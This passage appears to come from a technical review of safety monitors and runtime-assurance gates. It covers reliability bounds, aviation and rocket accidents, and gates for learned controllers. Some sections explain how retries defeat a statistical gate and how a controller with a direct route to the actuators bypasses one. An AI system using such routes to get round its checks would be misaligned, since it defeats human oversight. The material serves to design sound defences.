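| None | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100.1 | 100 |

(The bounds are in missed hazards per million hours. Without a monitor, the figure would be 1,000.)

If one controller failure in ten comes from something the monitor shares, even an otherwise perfect monitor can make the system at most ten times safer. As a rough rule, once the shared fraction is larger than *P*, money is better spent on a second sensor than on verifying the monitor. Few engineers will know the shared fraction to within a factor of ten, but they often know whether it is nearer 10 percent or 0.1 percent, which is enough to choose between the two.

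### The bound for false alarms

A matching formula covers false alarms:

rate of false alarms ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>.

*M*<sub>2</sub> is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms. *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this second way, meaning it could raise an alarm without cause, and *F*<sub>2</sub> is how often a monitor with this imperfection would do so.

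The controller's failure rate does not appear in this formula because a false alarm can happen in any hour of normal running, whereas a missed hazard requires the controller to fail first, which is rare. Suppose *P*<sub>2</sub> is 0.001, as before, and an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm every ten hours. Even if the controller and monitor share nothing, the bound is one false alarm in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the bound for missed hazards.

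Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that *P*<sub>2</sub> may have to be as low as one in a million where false alarms are dangerous. If a long run of realistic tests without a false alarm shows that *F*<sub>2</sub> is at most about 0.001 per hour, a *P*<sub>2</sub> of 0.001 gives the same protection. To compare designs, engineers can multiply each bound by the severity of that kind of failure and add the results. *P*<sub>2</sub> can be much larger for a monitor that only prompts a pilot to check the fuel than for one that resets the cockpit displays.

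### Who can put a number on *P*?

The bounds are only as accurate as the value of *P*, which an assessor has to judge. Nobody can measure it by counting, because there is only one monitor and it is either perfect or not. Littlewood and Rushby consider figures between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a very simple monitor whose developers have proved mathematically that it does what it should. Software tools can also generate a monitor directly from a precise statement of the property it has to check. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. They are encouraged by the service record of aviation software developed to the strictest standards, though very few failures are not quite evidence of perfection.

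In the 1986 experiment, six of the 27 programs never failed in a million tests. If those six were perfect, the probability that a program chosen at random from the group was imperfect was 21 in 27, or 0.78. A monitor with that value of *P* would reduce the bound by only 22 percent. The students had not proved anything about their programs, which averaged about 550 lines, so a verified monitor should do far better. But ordinary care and testing produced 0.78, so the improvement from there to 0.001 must come almost entirely from simplicity and proof.

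A proof shows only that the monitor checks its property correctly. The property may still be a poor sign of danger. The monitor on Flight 903, for example, correctly detected a roll rate above its limit. Littlewood and Rushby accept that *P* cannot cover this, because how well a property indicates danger varies from one situation to the next. This seriously limits the argument, because step 4 worked only because imperfection does not depend on the situation. If the property is least reliable in the same unusual situations where the controller fails, the covariance returns.

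### When one doubt affects both numbers

Step 4 also assumed that *p*<sub>A</sub> was known. An assessor is usually unsure of both *p*<sub>A</sub> and the monitor's chance of being imperfect, and a single doubt can raise the estimates of both. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers understood the hazard. If they did, the controller fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect. If they did not, the figures are one in 100 and one in ten. Multiplying the averages, about 0.0011 and 0.011, gives 12 in a million. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging and gives 100 in a million, about eight times as much.

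Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a probability *C* that some shared misunderstanding has made both systems useless. The bound for a pair like Sizewell's becomes roughly *C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>, where the capitals stand for the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, following a British practice of rejecting claims below about that level. With 0.001 for the complex system and 0.01 for the simple one, the total is 0.00002. If both values improved to 0.0001, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001 because *C* is unchanged.

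They think *C* is unnecessary for a monitored controller because the controller follows detailed requirements, while the monitor checks properties that come directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. They expect this difference to keep an assessor's doubts about the controller separate from doubts about the monitor. That seems optimistic if the same people wrote the requirements and the safety case, since someone who has overlooked a hazard will probably leave it out of both. A cautious assessor could keep a term like *C* in the formula for monitors too.

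Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Povyakalo put it. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 0.0001, and 90 percent confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is, can be 85 percent confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. This holds however the two doubts are related. It leaves a 15 percent chance that the pair fails more often than that, with no estimate of how much more often.

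### Settling for nearly perfect

Testing provides little evidence that a monitor is perfect, because a monitor that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass every test too. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even an infinite run of successful tests need not raise an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect.

They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that nobody would expect to see a failure in the system's lifetime. A reactor that needs an emergency shutdown twice a year for 50 years makes about 100 demands. For a 99 percent chance of getting through all of them, the failure probability *ε* has to be about 0.0001. If *p*<sub>B</sub> now stands for the probability that the simple system is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

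*P*(both fail) ≤ *ε* × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

Setting *ε* to zero gives the original formula. The new formula also gives credit for successful tests, though not much at first. In one of the paper's illustrations, *ε* is one in a million and the assessor initially believes that the simple system has at least a 90 percent chance of being perfect. The upper limit on *p*<sub>B</sub> falls from 0.10 to 0.047 after 1,000 successful tests and to 0.025 after 100,000, and becomes negligible only after ten million. If the assessor starts at 22 percent, a figure the paper takes from the 1986 experiment, the limit falls only from 0.78 to 0.74 after 100,000 tests.

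Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much the leftover doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 0.00001 and 95 percent confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 0.01. If nothing else is certain, the pair's average failure probability could be as high as about 0.05, because there could be a 5 percent chance that both systems always fail. If the assessor makes the same two claims but can also rule out any *p*<sub>A</sub> above 0.001 and any *p*<sub>B</sub> above 0.1, the bound drops to about five in a million, roughly 10,000 times lower.

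## Accidents in which the monitor shared the controller's fault

The bound for a monitored controller includes a term, *M*, for failures caused by something the controller and monitor share. Engineers have to estimate *M* in advance, usually with little evidence. Investigators can sometimes identify what the two shared afterward, as they did for a fuel emergency on one airliner, a sudden dive on another and the loss of a rocket.

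### The A340 with fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 carrying 311 people lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands, 11 hours after leaving Hong Kong. The tank feeding that engine was empty, although the aircraft still had more than 25,000 kilograms of fuel. The official British report, *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), traces the problem back almost eight hours.

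The controller was a pair of fuel computers. Each engine draws fuel from its own inner wing tank, and the active computer refills those tanks from the others by running pumps and opening valves. Each computer rates its own condition from 0 (no faults) to 7 (a failed processor), and the one with the better rating becomes active.

At 19:34 UTC, the computer in charge lost the outputs that command the pumps and valves, and it had probably also lost both of the data links that carry its warnings. The other computer should have taken over, but earlier faults may have given it a worse grade. A computer was graded 4 if it lost its command outputs or both data links, and 5, a worse grade, if its two processors disagreed. These disagreements were common because the processors' clocks drifted apart. A computer that could not move any valves could therefore rank above one with a routine timing fault.

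Investigators could not establish the actual grades during the flight, and bench tests found no fault in either computer. On one of 38 later test flights, the computer that had probably been in charge had a serious failure related to its command outputs and stopped sending data. The other computer took over correctly that time, but the manufacturer of the fuel control system showed on a test bench that the takeover could fail. When the manufacturer gave the standby computer a grade of 5 and disabled the command outputs of the computer in charge, that computer reported a fault but stayed in charge.

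The aircraft also had a separate passive monitor, made up of two other units that read the fuel probes and sent a signal when the fuel in either of the outer two inner tanks fell to between 704 and 840 kilograms. But the flight warning computers, which produce the cockpit alarms, ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The standby fuel computer was still sending data, so the pilots got no warning. In a later bench test under the same condition, the warning computers again produced no alarm, as their specification required.

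The controller and the monitor therefore relied on the same assumption, that the fuel is being managed properly as long as one fuel computer seems to be working. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a flawed concept of "healthiness" that put common-cause faults into the requirements for both sets of computers. They suggest that the designers suppressed the separate signal to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can determine the fuel level more accurately.

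The pilots were the last safeguard. They opened the fuel page six times between 21:00 and 03:02, never for more than about 12 seconds. It showed the correct quantities, but they stayed green because only the computer in charge could turn them amber. The total fuel quantity was also about right, and no procedure required the pilots to check how the fuel was distributed. They knew that one fuel computer had a fault, but such faults had appeared on 39 percent of the airline's A340-600 flights in the previous three months. When a second engine began to fail, the commander opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, and the engine recovered. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

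Airbus revised the fuel computers' software. It also designed wiring to carry the low-fuel signal directly to the warning computers, and software to make those computers accept the signal whatever state the fuel computers were in. Barnett asked regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airliners, as European rules already did for helicopters. The European regulator agreed in 2006 and planned to change its rules by early 2009. The US regulator, which had proposed a low-fuel alert in 1987 and withdrawn the proposal in 2002, did not adopt Barnett's recommendation to review existing aircraft.

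### The A330 that compared three sensors

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Learmonth, Western Australia, when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost all the unbelted occupants against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

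The computers had acted on a false angle of attack. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how their checks failed to reject it. Three separate units measured the angle, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single brief error, but that day the first unit sent repeated spikes. When two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could accept the second one as the stored value expired.

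The 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, and Boeing's remedy included comparing two. The A330 already compared three, and two of them were right throughout the accident flight. Its weakness was in the processing after the sensors. In a footnote on the A330 accident, Littlewood and Rushby point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the systems that use the data are diverse.

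The faulty unit monitored itself with built-in tests, but none of them could detect this kind of fault, so the unit labelled the false angles as valid. Its manufacturer had not identified the fault in its safety analysis. Airbus, which had built a second layer of protection, had also not fully considered what this kind of failure, with frequent spikes from one unit, might do.

The ATSB knew of no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and found that the design met the certification limit for a failure of this severity. Testing alone could hardly have demonstrated such a low rate. A targeted test might still have exposed the flaw if someone had thought to feed in repeated spikes and vary the interval between them.

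Investigators never found out what triggered the fault in the unit, which worked normally once someone switched it off and on again. Its manufacturer could therefore improve the self-tests but could do little to prevent a recurrence. According to a separate notice (ATSB, 2011), Airbus's new algorithm is unaffected by incorrect data from any one of the three units, so this remedy did not depend on knowing the cause.

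### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that both units that measured the rocket's motion had shut themselves down.

The rocket had two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a backup. The main computer, which steered the rocket, would switch to the backup if the active unit failed. Each unit also checked its own calculations, and its specification required it to stop its processor after any software error. Stopping makes sense if a broken part caused the error, because the other unit is unlikely to break at the same moment.

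On Ariane 5, the error came from the software. The active unit and its backup both tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. The backup stopped first. The active unit stopped in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later, and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

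The calculation that failed was useless after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for a while so that staff could resume an interrupted countdown without spending at least 45 minutes realigning the unit. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but engineers kept the requirement, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

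The engineers had also looked for this kind of error. An analysis found seven variables that might not fit their format, and the engineers protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's load, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test that simulated the new trajectory would have revealed the problem, but nobody ran one, and the full flight simulations used software stand-ins for both units.

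Different software in the backup might have saved the rocket, because another programmer might have protected the number or given it more space. But that would have been luck, since the specification didn't describe how Ariane 5 would fly and would have required both programs to stop after any error.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends switching off the alignment calculation immediately after lift-off and testing the complete system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible. It also says no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. Furniss, in Flight International, put the cost of the board's 14 recommendations at up to $320 million.

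### What a controller and monitor can share

A remedy for one kind of sharing may do nothing about another.

| What they share | Example | A remedy that helps | A remedy that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor | The A340's fuel probes, which serve the fuel computers and the low-fuel signal (they worked that night) | A second instrument, preferably one that measures something else | More careful checking of the monitor's software |
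| A platform | The software and type of processor in both Ariane units | A different computer running different software | A second copy of the same computer |
| A requirement | Ariane's rule that any software error stops the processor | Reviewing inherited requirements for each new machine | Separate hardware, or a second team with the same specification |
| A model of the world | Assumptions about Ariane's speed, or about how the A330's sensors could fail | Tests with realistic data and unusual faults | A proof that takes the model as given |
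| A definition of "healthy" | The A340's grades for its fuel computers | Checking results, such as whether fuel reaches the tank | A separate sensor whose alarm the other computers can suppress |

Separate hardware does not protect against an error in a shared requirement, because both machines will carry out the same wrong instruction. Each Ariane unit had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and processor, but the two stopped within a tenth of a second of each other.

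A false model of the world can be harder to find than a bad requirement, because people may never write it down where a reviewer would look. The Ariane partners had agreed on their assumption about the unprotected numbers, but Lions found no direct justification for it in the source code, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. More reviewers would not have helped much unless someone had given them the trajectory and asked whether the numbers would fit.

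Definitions of "healthy" can be too loose or too strict. The A340's rules left a computer in charge when it could no longer command anything, while Ariane's rules shut down two units that had nothing physically wrong with them. In all three cases, other equipment relied on a component's report about itself: the fuel computer's grade, the A330 unit's "valid" label and the Ariane units' declarations of failure. Better evidence was available on the A340, where both fuel computers recorded that pumps and valves had not responded, but they logged this as a fault in the pumps and valves.

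The Ariane board's advice that sensors should keep sending data is sound only if the receiving computer can judge the data without trusting the sender's label, for example by comparing it with other sources. The A330's faulty unit kept sending data, and people got hurt because the flight-control computers used it.

### Choosing what to monitor

Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case, not from the component's own specification. They say critical software usually meets its specification, and the mistakes are often in the specification itself. The A340's warning computers, for example, did what their specification required while an engine ran out of fuel. A specification typically lists tasks, such as opening a valve at a certain fuel level, while a safety case states conditions that must stay true, such as fuel being in the right tanks.

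The A340 incident allows a rough test of this advice because investigators reconstructed how the fuel ran out in the tank that fed the first engine to fail. Some of the times in the table are estimates that assume steady fuel use between reported levels.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank | What a monitor could have detected | Warning before the tank was empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | A refill from the centre tank is due but does not start | 7 hours 47 minutes |
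| About 23:30 | 8,600 kg | The tank is at half its refill level while the centre tank still holds fuel | About 4 hours |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | The fuel computers' own low-fuel limit | 30 minutes |
| About 03:05 | 704–840 kg | The separate low-fuel signal | 21 to 25 minutes |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | The engine is about to lose power | None |

Monitoring the distribution of fuel would have given the pilots hours to move it by hand, but only if the alarm reached them. The fuel computers already had a warning for failed transfers, which was due at 19:41 but never reached the pilots, probably because the computer in charge had lost its data links. The monitor would therefore have had to be outside the fuel computers, and the warning computers would have had to accept its alarm without first checking whether a fuel computer was working.

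Littlewood and Rushby expect few false alarms from such a monitor, and they think one would do little harm because the pilots would simply follow a standard procedure. The second point seems too optimistic for this aircraft, whose crews had learned to treat fuel-computer faults as routine. A loose limit would help. The 17,200-kilogram level is part of the fuel computers' own refill logic, so a monitor that used it might copy a mistake in that logic and could raise an alarm whenever a refill was slightly late. The half-full limit in the table is only an illustration, but it relies on little more than the principle that an engine's tank should not run low while fuel meant for it sits elsewhere. It would still have given about four hours' warning.

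A distribution monitor that used the existing fuel probes would still share sensors with the controller. If a probe read too high, the fuel computers might not refill the tank and the monitor might not detect that it was low. Airbus's modification has the same limitation, since its low-fuel signal comes from the units that supply the fuel computers with their data. Barnett's stricter recommendation to regulators was for a warning independent of both the fuel gauges and the fuel computers.

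## Guarantees that survive a change of controller

Safety engineers traditionally change a critical system as little as possible and document every change, whereas developers of learned controllers revise them often. Carmakers, for example, keep retraining the driving network on data from their test fleets. If each version needed its own safety case, engineers would barely finish the argument for one before the next arrived.

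Developers would prefer a safety case that rests on the gate alone, so that they could retrain or replace the controller without reopening the case. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write that a stated goal of an aviation standard they were helping to revise is to let manufacturers upgrade an unproven function after certification with as little recertification as possible. Whether the gate's guarantee still holds after the controller changes depends on what kind of guarantee it is.

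### Why a measured success rate does not carry over

A tempting shortcut is to multiply the rate at which the controller gets into danger by the share of those dangers the monitor fails to stop. After retraining, engineers would only have to remeasure the first figure.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this shortcut in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a neural network at five successive stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. The monitor had its own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and could brake the car. For every crash, they replayed the last two seconds with the monitor's brakes enabled to see whether the monitor would have prevented it. The table compares the two safest versions.

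| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

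The fifth version drove better by itself, but the car as a whole was less safe. More training had taught the network to handle many of the dangers that the monitor was good at catching, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. A prediction based on the old monitor figures would have been 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over four levels of traffic, but the true figure was 0.174.

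These were very bad drivers, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result still rules out the shortcut as a general argument. The monitor's success rate depends partly on the controller, because the controller determines which dangers the monitor faces. Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem by using the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which does not depend on the controller. But someone still has to measure the new controller's failure rate.

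### How retries defeat a 5 percent error rate

A stronger guarantee would hold for every possible controller, including the worst. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a gate needs to provide such a guarantee, beginning with a common kind of gate that fails to provide it.

This gate runs a statistical test on each command that the controller proposes. If the proposal is unsafe, the test wrongly admits it 5 percent of the time. That might seem to limit the risk to 5 percent, but many modern controllers try again after a rejection, or generate a batch of proposals and use one that passes. If the controller proposes *k* unsafe commands and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

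1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Unsafe proposals | Independent errors | Worst case | All tests err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

In the worst case, the errors never coincide, so each new attempt adds another 5 percent. In the last column, all the tests err together, so retrying gains nothing. Engineers seldom know which column applies. A controller can defeat the gate without trying to, by making many varied attempts.

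The danger also depends on how often the controller proposes something safe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same problem for AI systems that generate several answers and submit one that a checker accepts. If a fraction *p* of the candidates are good, and the checker accepts good ones with probability *τ* and bad ones with probability *f*, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

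*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a gate admits 90 percent of safe commands and 5 percent of unsafe ones. If 99 percent of the controller's proposals are safe, about one in 1,800 admitted commands is unsafe. If the controller is retrained and only half its proposals are safe, the figure rises to one in 19, even though the gate is unchanged.

One remedy is to limit the number of attempts and make each test stricter. With at most ten attempts per decision and an error rate of 0.5 percent each, the total risk is at most 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. However, the gate itself must count the attempts, and a stricter test will reject more safe commands.

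### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose a more thorough repair. Before considering any proposal, the gate works out a whole set of permitted actions, and what engineers certify is that this set contains no unsafe action. An action counts as safe here if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. In symbols, the requirement is

*P*(*Â* ⊄ *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*)) ≤ *α*

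where *x* is the machine's true state, *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) is the set of all actions that are safe in that state, and *Â* is the set that the gate permits. The symbol ⊄ means "is not contained in", so *α* limits the chance that the permitted set includes even one unsafe action.

For the car 50 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, the continuous filter described earlier permits any acceleration up to 2 m/s². Whether that range is correct does not depend on what the controller proposes. If it is correct, the filter will accept no unsafe proposal, however many the controller submits.

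Wan and colleagues prove that this requirement is necessary and sufficient for a gate to limit the chance that an unsafe proposal takes effect, whichever controller makes it. An unsafe proposal can take effect only if it is in the permitted set, so that chance is never more than the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. The two chances are equal for the worst possible controller, which has access to the true state and proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, so no weaker requirement would be enough.

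A gate can still examine proposals one at a time. In the black-box version of Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues simulate each plan and accept it only if the whole plan is safe. If that check is correct, every plan it could accept is safe, so the check defines a certified set without listing its members. The retry example fails because each proposal has a fresh chance of getting a wrong verdict.

The guarantee also requires a no-bypass condition. The controller's proposal takes effect if it is in the permitted set, the fallback takes effect otherwise, and the controller must have no other route to the motors or brakes. If the controller commands the brakes directly 1 percent of the time, and those commands are always unsafe, then unsafe commands take effect at least 1 percent of the time, however good the gate is. A forgotten maintenance connection could be enough to let the controller bypass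 the gate. The proof also assumes a single gate, so a car with separate gates for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

With these conditions in place, the risk over a run of *T* decisions has a simple limit:

*P*(any violation) ≤ *α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>*T*</sub> + *η*.

Each *α* is the risk that the set is faulty at one decision. The last term, *η*, is the chance that the design-time argument is wrong, for example because the fallback does not work as engineers believed.

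If the design-time argument holds and every permitted set contains only safe actions, each command that takes effect is either a safe proposal or the fallback, which starts from a state it can handle, so the machine stays within its limits. A violation therefore requires a faulty design argument or at least one faulty set, and its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these individual faults. Because that sum has no term for the controller, engineers can retrain the controller, or even replace it in the middle of a run, without changing the bound.

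### Keeping the sum small

A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty set, the limit for the hour is 3.6 percent plus *η*. If the chance is 5 percent, the sum reaches 100 percent after 20 decisions and the limit is useless.

Wan and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error. A gate cannot determine the exact state, so it tracks the range of states consistent with its measurements and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The true state might lie outside that range, or the gate's calculation might be wrong. The second error disappears if the calculation follows a fixed rule that engineers have verified and uses no random sampling. The limit then becomes Γ + *η*, where Γ is the chance that the true state leaves the range at any time during the run. Because Γ covers the whole run, it is added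 once rather than for every decision.

The ranges for all the measured quantities have to be calculated together. If each of 13 quantities has a 95 percent range and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are inside their ranges is about 51 percent. To get 95 percent for the whole set, each range has to extend about 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

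The range must also hold no matter what the controller does, and many statistical guarantees do not meet this condition. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a learned controller and its filter together by running them for many trials and counting failures. This is a sound way to certify a finished product, but the certificate covers one fixed controller, and any further training invalidates it.

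*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends checking detection errors, response delays and the chance of recovery together whenever the controller, the monitor or the fallback changes. This is stricter than Wan and colleagues' rule, under which a new controller needs no new safety argument, but each can be right for a different kind of monitor. Most monitors in use have measured success rates, like the one in the driving simulator, and they need the joint check. Only a gate that meets the worst-case conditions can skip it when the controller changes. In any design, a change to the gate or its fallback means the safety case must be reviewed again.

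### What a new controller can still spoil

A poor controller cannot raise the limit on violations, but it can make the machine useless. If its proposals are rarely in the permitted set, the fallback will control the machine most of the time. Frequent corrections can also hide how bad the controller has become, so *Who Improves the Robot?* calls for logs that distinguish the commands the controller proposed from those that took effect.

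The guarantee also covers only the hazards that the gate was built to prevent. For example, a gate that checks only the distance to the wall ahead will not stop a retrained controller from reversing into someone. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural network with a continuous filter could satisfy two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria. They found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet directly. One calls for a plan to verify every function, and they saw no limit to what an argument based on the filter could support for this criterion. The other requires engineers to show that the software does not contribute to hazards. The filter could satisfy this only in part, because its proof does not cover hazards outside its constraints.

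A new controller may also take the machine into operating conditions the old one never reached. Nagarajan and colleagues allow the controller to operate only where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. The gate has to enforce those boundaries too. If a retrained controller flies faster than before, the old safety case holds only if the gate covers the higher speed or prevents it. Zheng and colleagues point out that an update that respects the agreed interface may need only a local check, while a changed boundary between components can invalidate several later claims.

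The hardest term to justify is probably *η*, because it has to hold even for the worst controller. When Jäger's group made their delivery robot's controller steer the wrong way, they exposed errors in the gate's model that a gentler controller might never have revealed. Wan and colleagues' paper is purely mathematical and takes the safe actions and the design-time argument as given, so it leaves this work to the engineers of each machine.

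### When the sensors cannot tell safe from unsafe

A gate can certify a set of actions only if it has enough information about the state. Suppose a car is 50 metres from a wall and moving at 22 metres per second, and the controller proposes to hold that speed for another 0.1 seconds. That would leave 47.8 metres. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 30 metres to stop. On a wet road, braking at 5 m/s², it needs 48.4 metres and hits the wall. Holding the speed is therefore safe only on the dry road, and the gate has to approve or reject it using a camera that can barely distinguish wet from dry.

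Wan and colleagues prove that any gate in this position must satisfy

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

- *α* is the risk in the dangerous state: the highest chance, when the road is wet, that the permitted set contains an unsafe action.
- *β* is the chance that the gate refuses the useful action when it is safe, so 1 − *β* is the gate's usefulness. Here it is the chance that the gate lets the car hold its speed on a dry road.
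- *δ* measures how well the evidence separates the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any possible result. At 0 the states look identical, and at 1 the gate can always tell them apart.

Suppose *δ* is 0.1 and the designers want the gate to be useful 90 percent of the time, so *β* is 0.1. Then *α* must be at least 0.8. On a dry road, the gate lets the car hold its speed in at least 90 percent of cases. Because the evidence differs so little, changing the road to wet can lower that figure by at most 10 percentage points, so the gate still permits the action at least 80 percent of the time when it leads to a crash. If the designers accept a usefulness of 50 percent, the minimum risk falls to 0.4. To reduce it to zero, they would have to accept a usefulness of 10 percent.

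The 0.8 figure applies only when the road is wet. If only one approach in 1,000 is on a wet road, the average risk from this decision could be as low as 0.0008. But that average depends on how often the car gets into such situations, which the controller influences. A new controller that drives faster in the rain would raise the average, so a safety case based on it might no longer hold.

More measurements may help, such as tapping the brakes to test the grip. But in a standard model with normally distributed noise, the upper limit that Wan and colleagues derive for *δ* grows only with the square root of the number of measurements, so doubling the limit takes four times as many measurements. If no available measurement responds to the difference between the two states, *δ* stays at zero however long the gate waits.

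Three options remain for a gate that must be safe in every state it cannot exclude.

**The design can rule out the dangerous state.** If the vehicle operates only in a warehouse with a dry floor, the gate never has to detect a wet one. The warehouse's owner then has to keep the floor dry, and that requirement becomes part of *η*.

**The gate permits only actions that are safe in both states.** For the next 0.1 seconds, braking at 1.4 m/s² or harder keeps the car recoverable on either surface. The controller can choose how hard to brake within that range, and the gate never determines which surface the car is on.

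When no proposal is safe in both states, the gate falls back to full braking, which helps only if full braking works in both. It does at 22 metres per second, with 1.6 metres to spare on the wet road, but it would not at 25. The gate therefore has to act while the car is still slow enough for full braking to work on the wet road.

A designer could also accept a known risk in the ambiguous state, but would then give up the worst-case guarantee. In this design, better sensors mainly give the controller more freedom, because they narrow the range of possible states and so let the gate permit more actions.

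### Letting the monitor use the controller's outputs

A cautious monitor can be so restrictive that people stop using it. The controller often has information that would help the monitor be less restrictive, such as where the lanes are, but using it seems to defeat the purpose of a separate monitor. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can repeat the planner's error if the two share a corrupted camera stream, map or internal representation of the scene. Nagarajan and colleagues allow a monitor to use unproven data only after suitable processing or consistency checks.

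Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to define when the exchange is safe. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a neural network drives the car and a simpler monitor detects obstacles with LiDAR. The monitor is guaranteed to find any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed, and this determines the highest speed at which the car can certainly stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a car parked in the next lane.

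Synergistic Simplex adds two-way messages between the monitor and the network. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends it the constraint the action would violate, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new proposal. It checks that proposal too and falls back to braking only if the check fails again. This is safe because the system executes only actions that passed the check or the fallback. Bansal and colleagues assume the check never approves an unsafe action, so the second attempt adds no risk. With a statistical test that errs 5 percent of the time, two independent attempts would raise the risk to almost 10 percent.

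Messages from the network to the monitor need more care. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show how a fault in one function can spread to another. Whether the monitor may use a function's output depends on the function's position in the diagram relative to the network's obstacle detector, whose faults the monitor protects against.

| Function | Relation to the obstacle detector | Possible example | May the monitor use it? |
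|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither depends on the other | Lane detection | Yes, because a fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor this way |
| Upstream | The obstacle detector depends on it | Preparation of the sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
| Downstream | It depends on the obstacle detector | Route planning | Not under the present proof, because it would create a loop |

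The monitor in this design uses lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

They tested this in a driving simulator by making the network behave as though the road were clear, with ten runs for each design. With an obstacle in its lane, the car crashed every time under the network alone and always stopped under Perception Simplex and the new design. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but how often it finished the route depended on the design.

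| Obstacle in the next lane | Routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|
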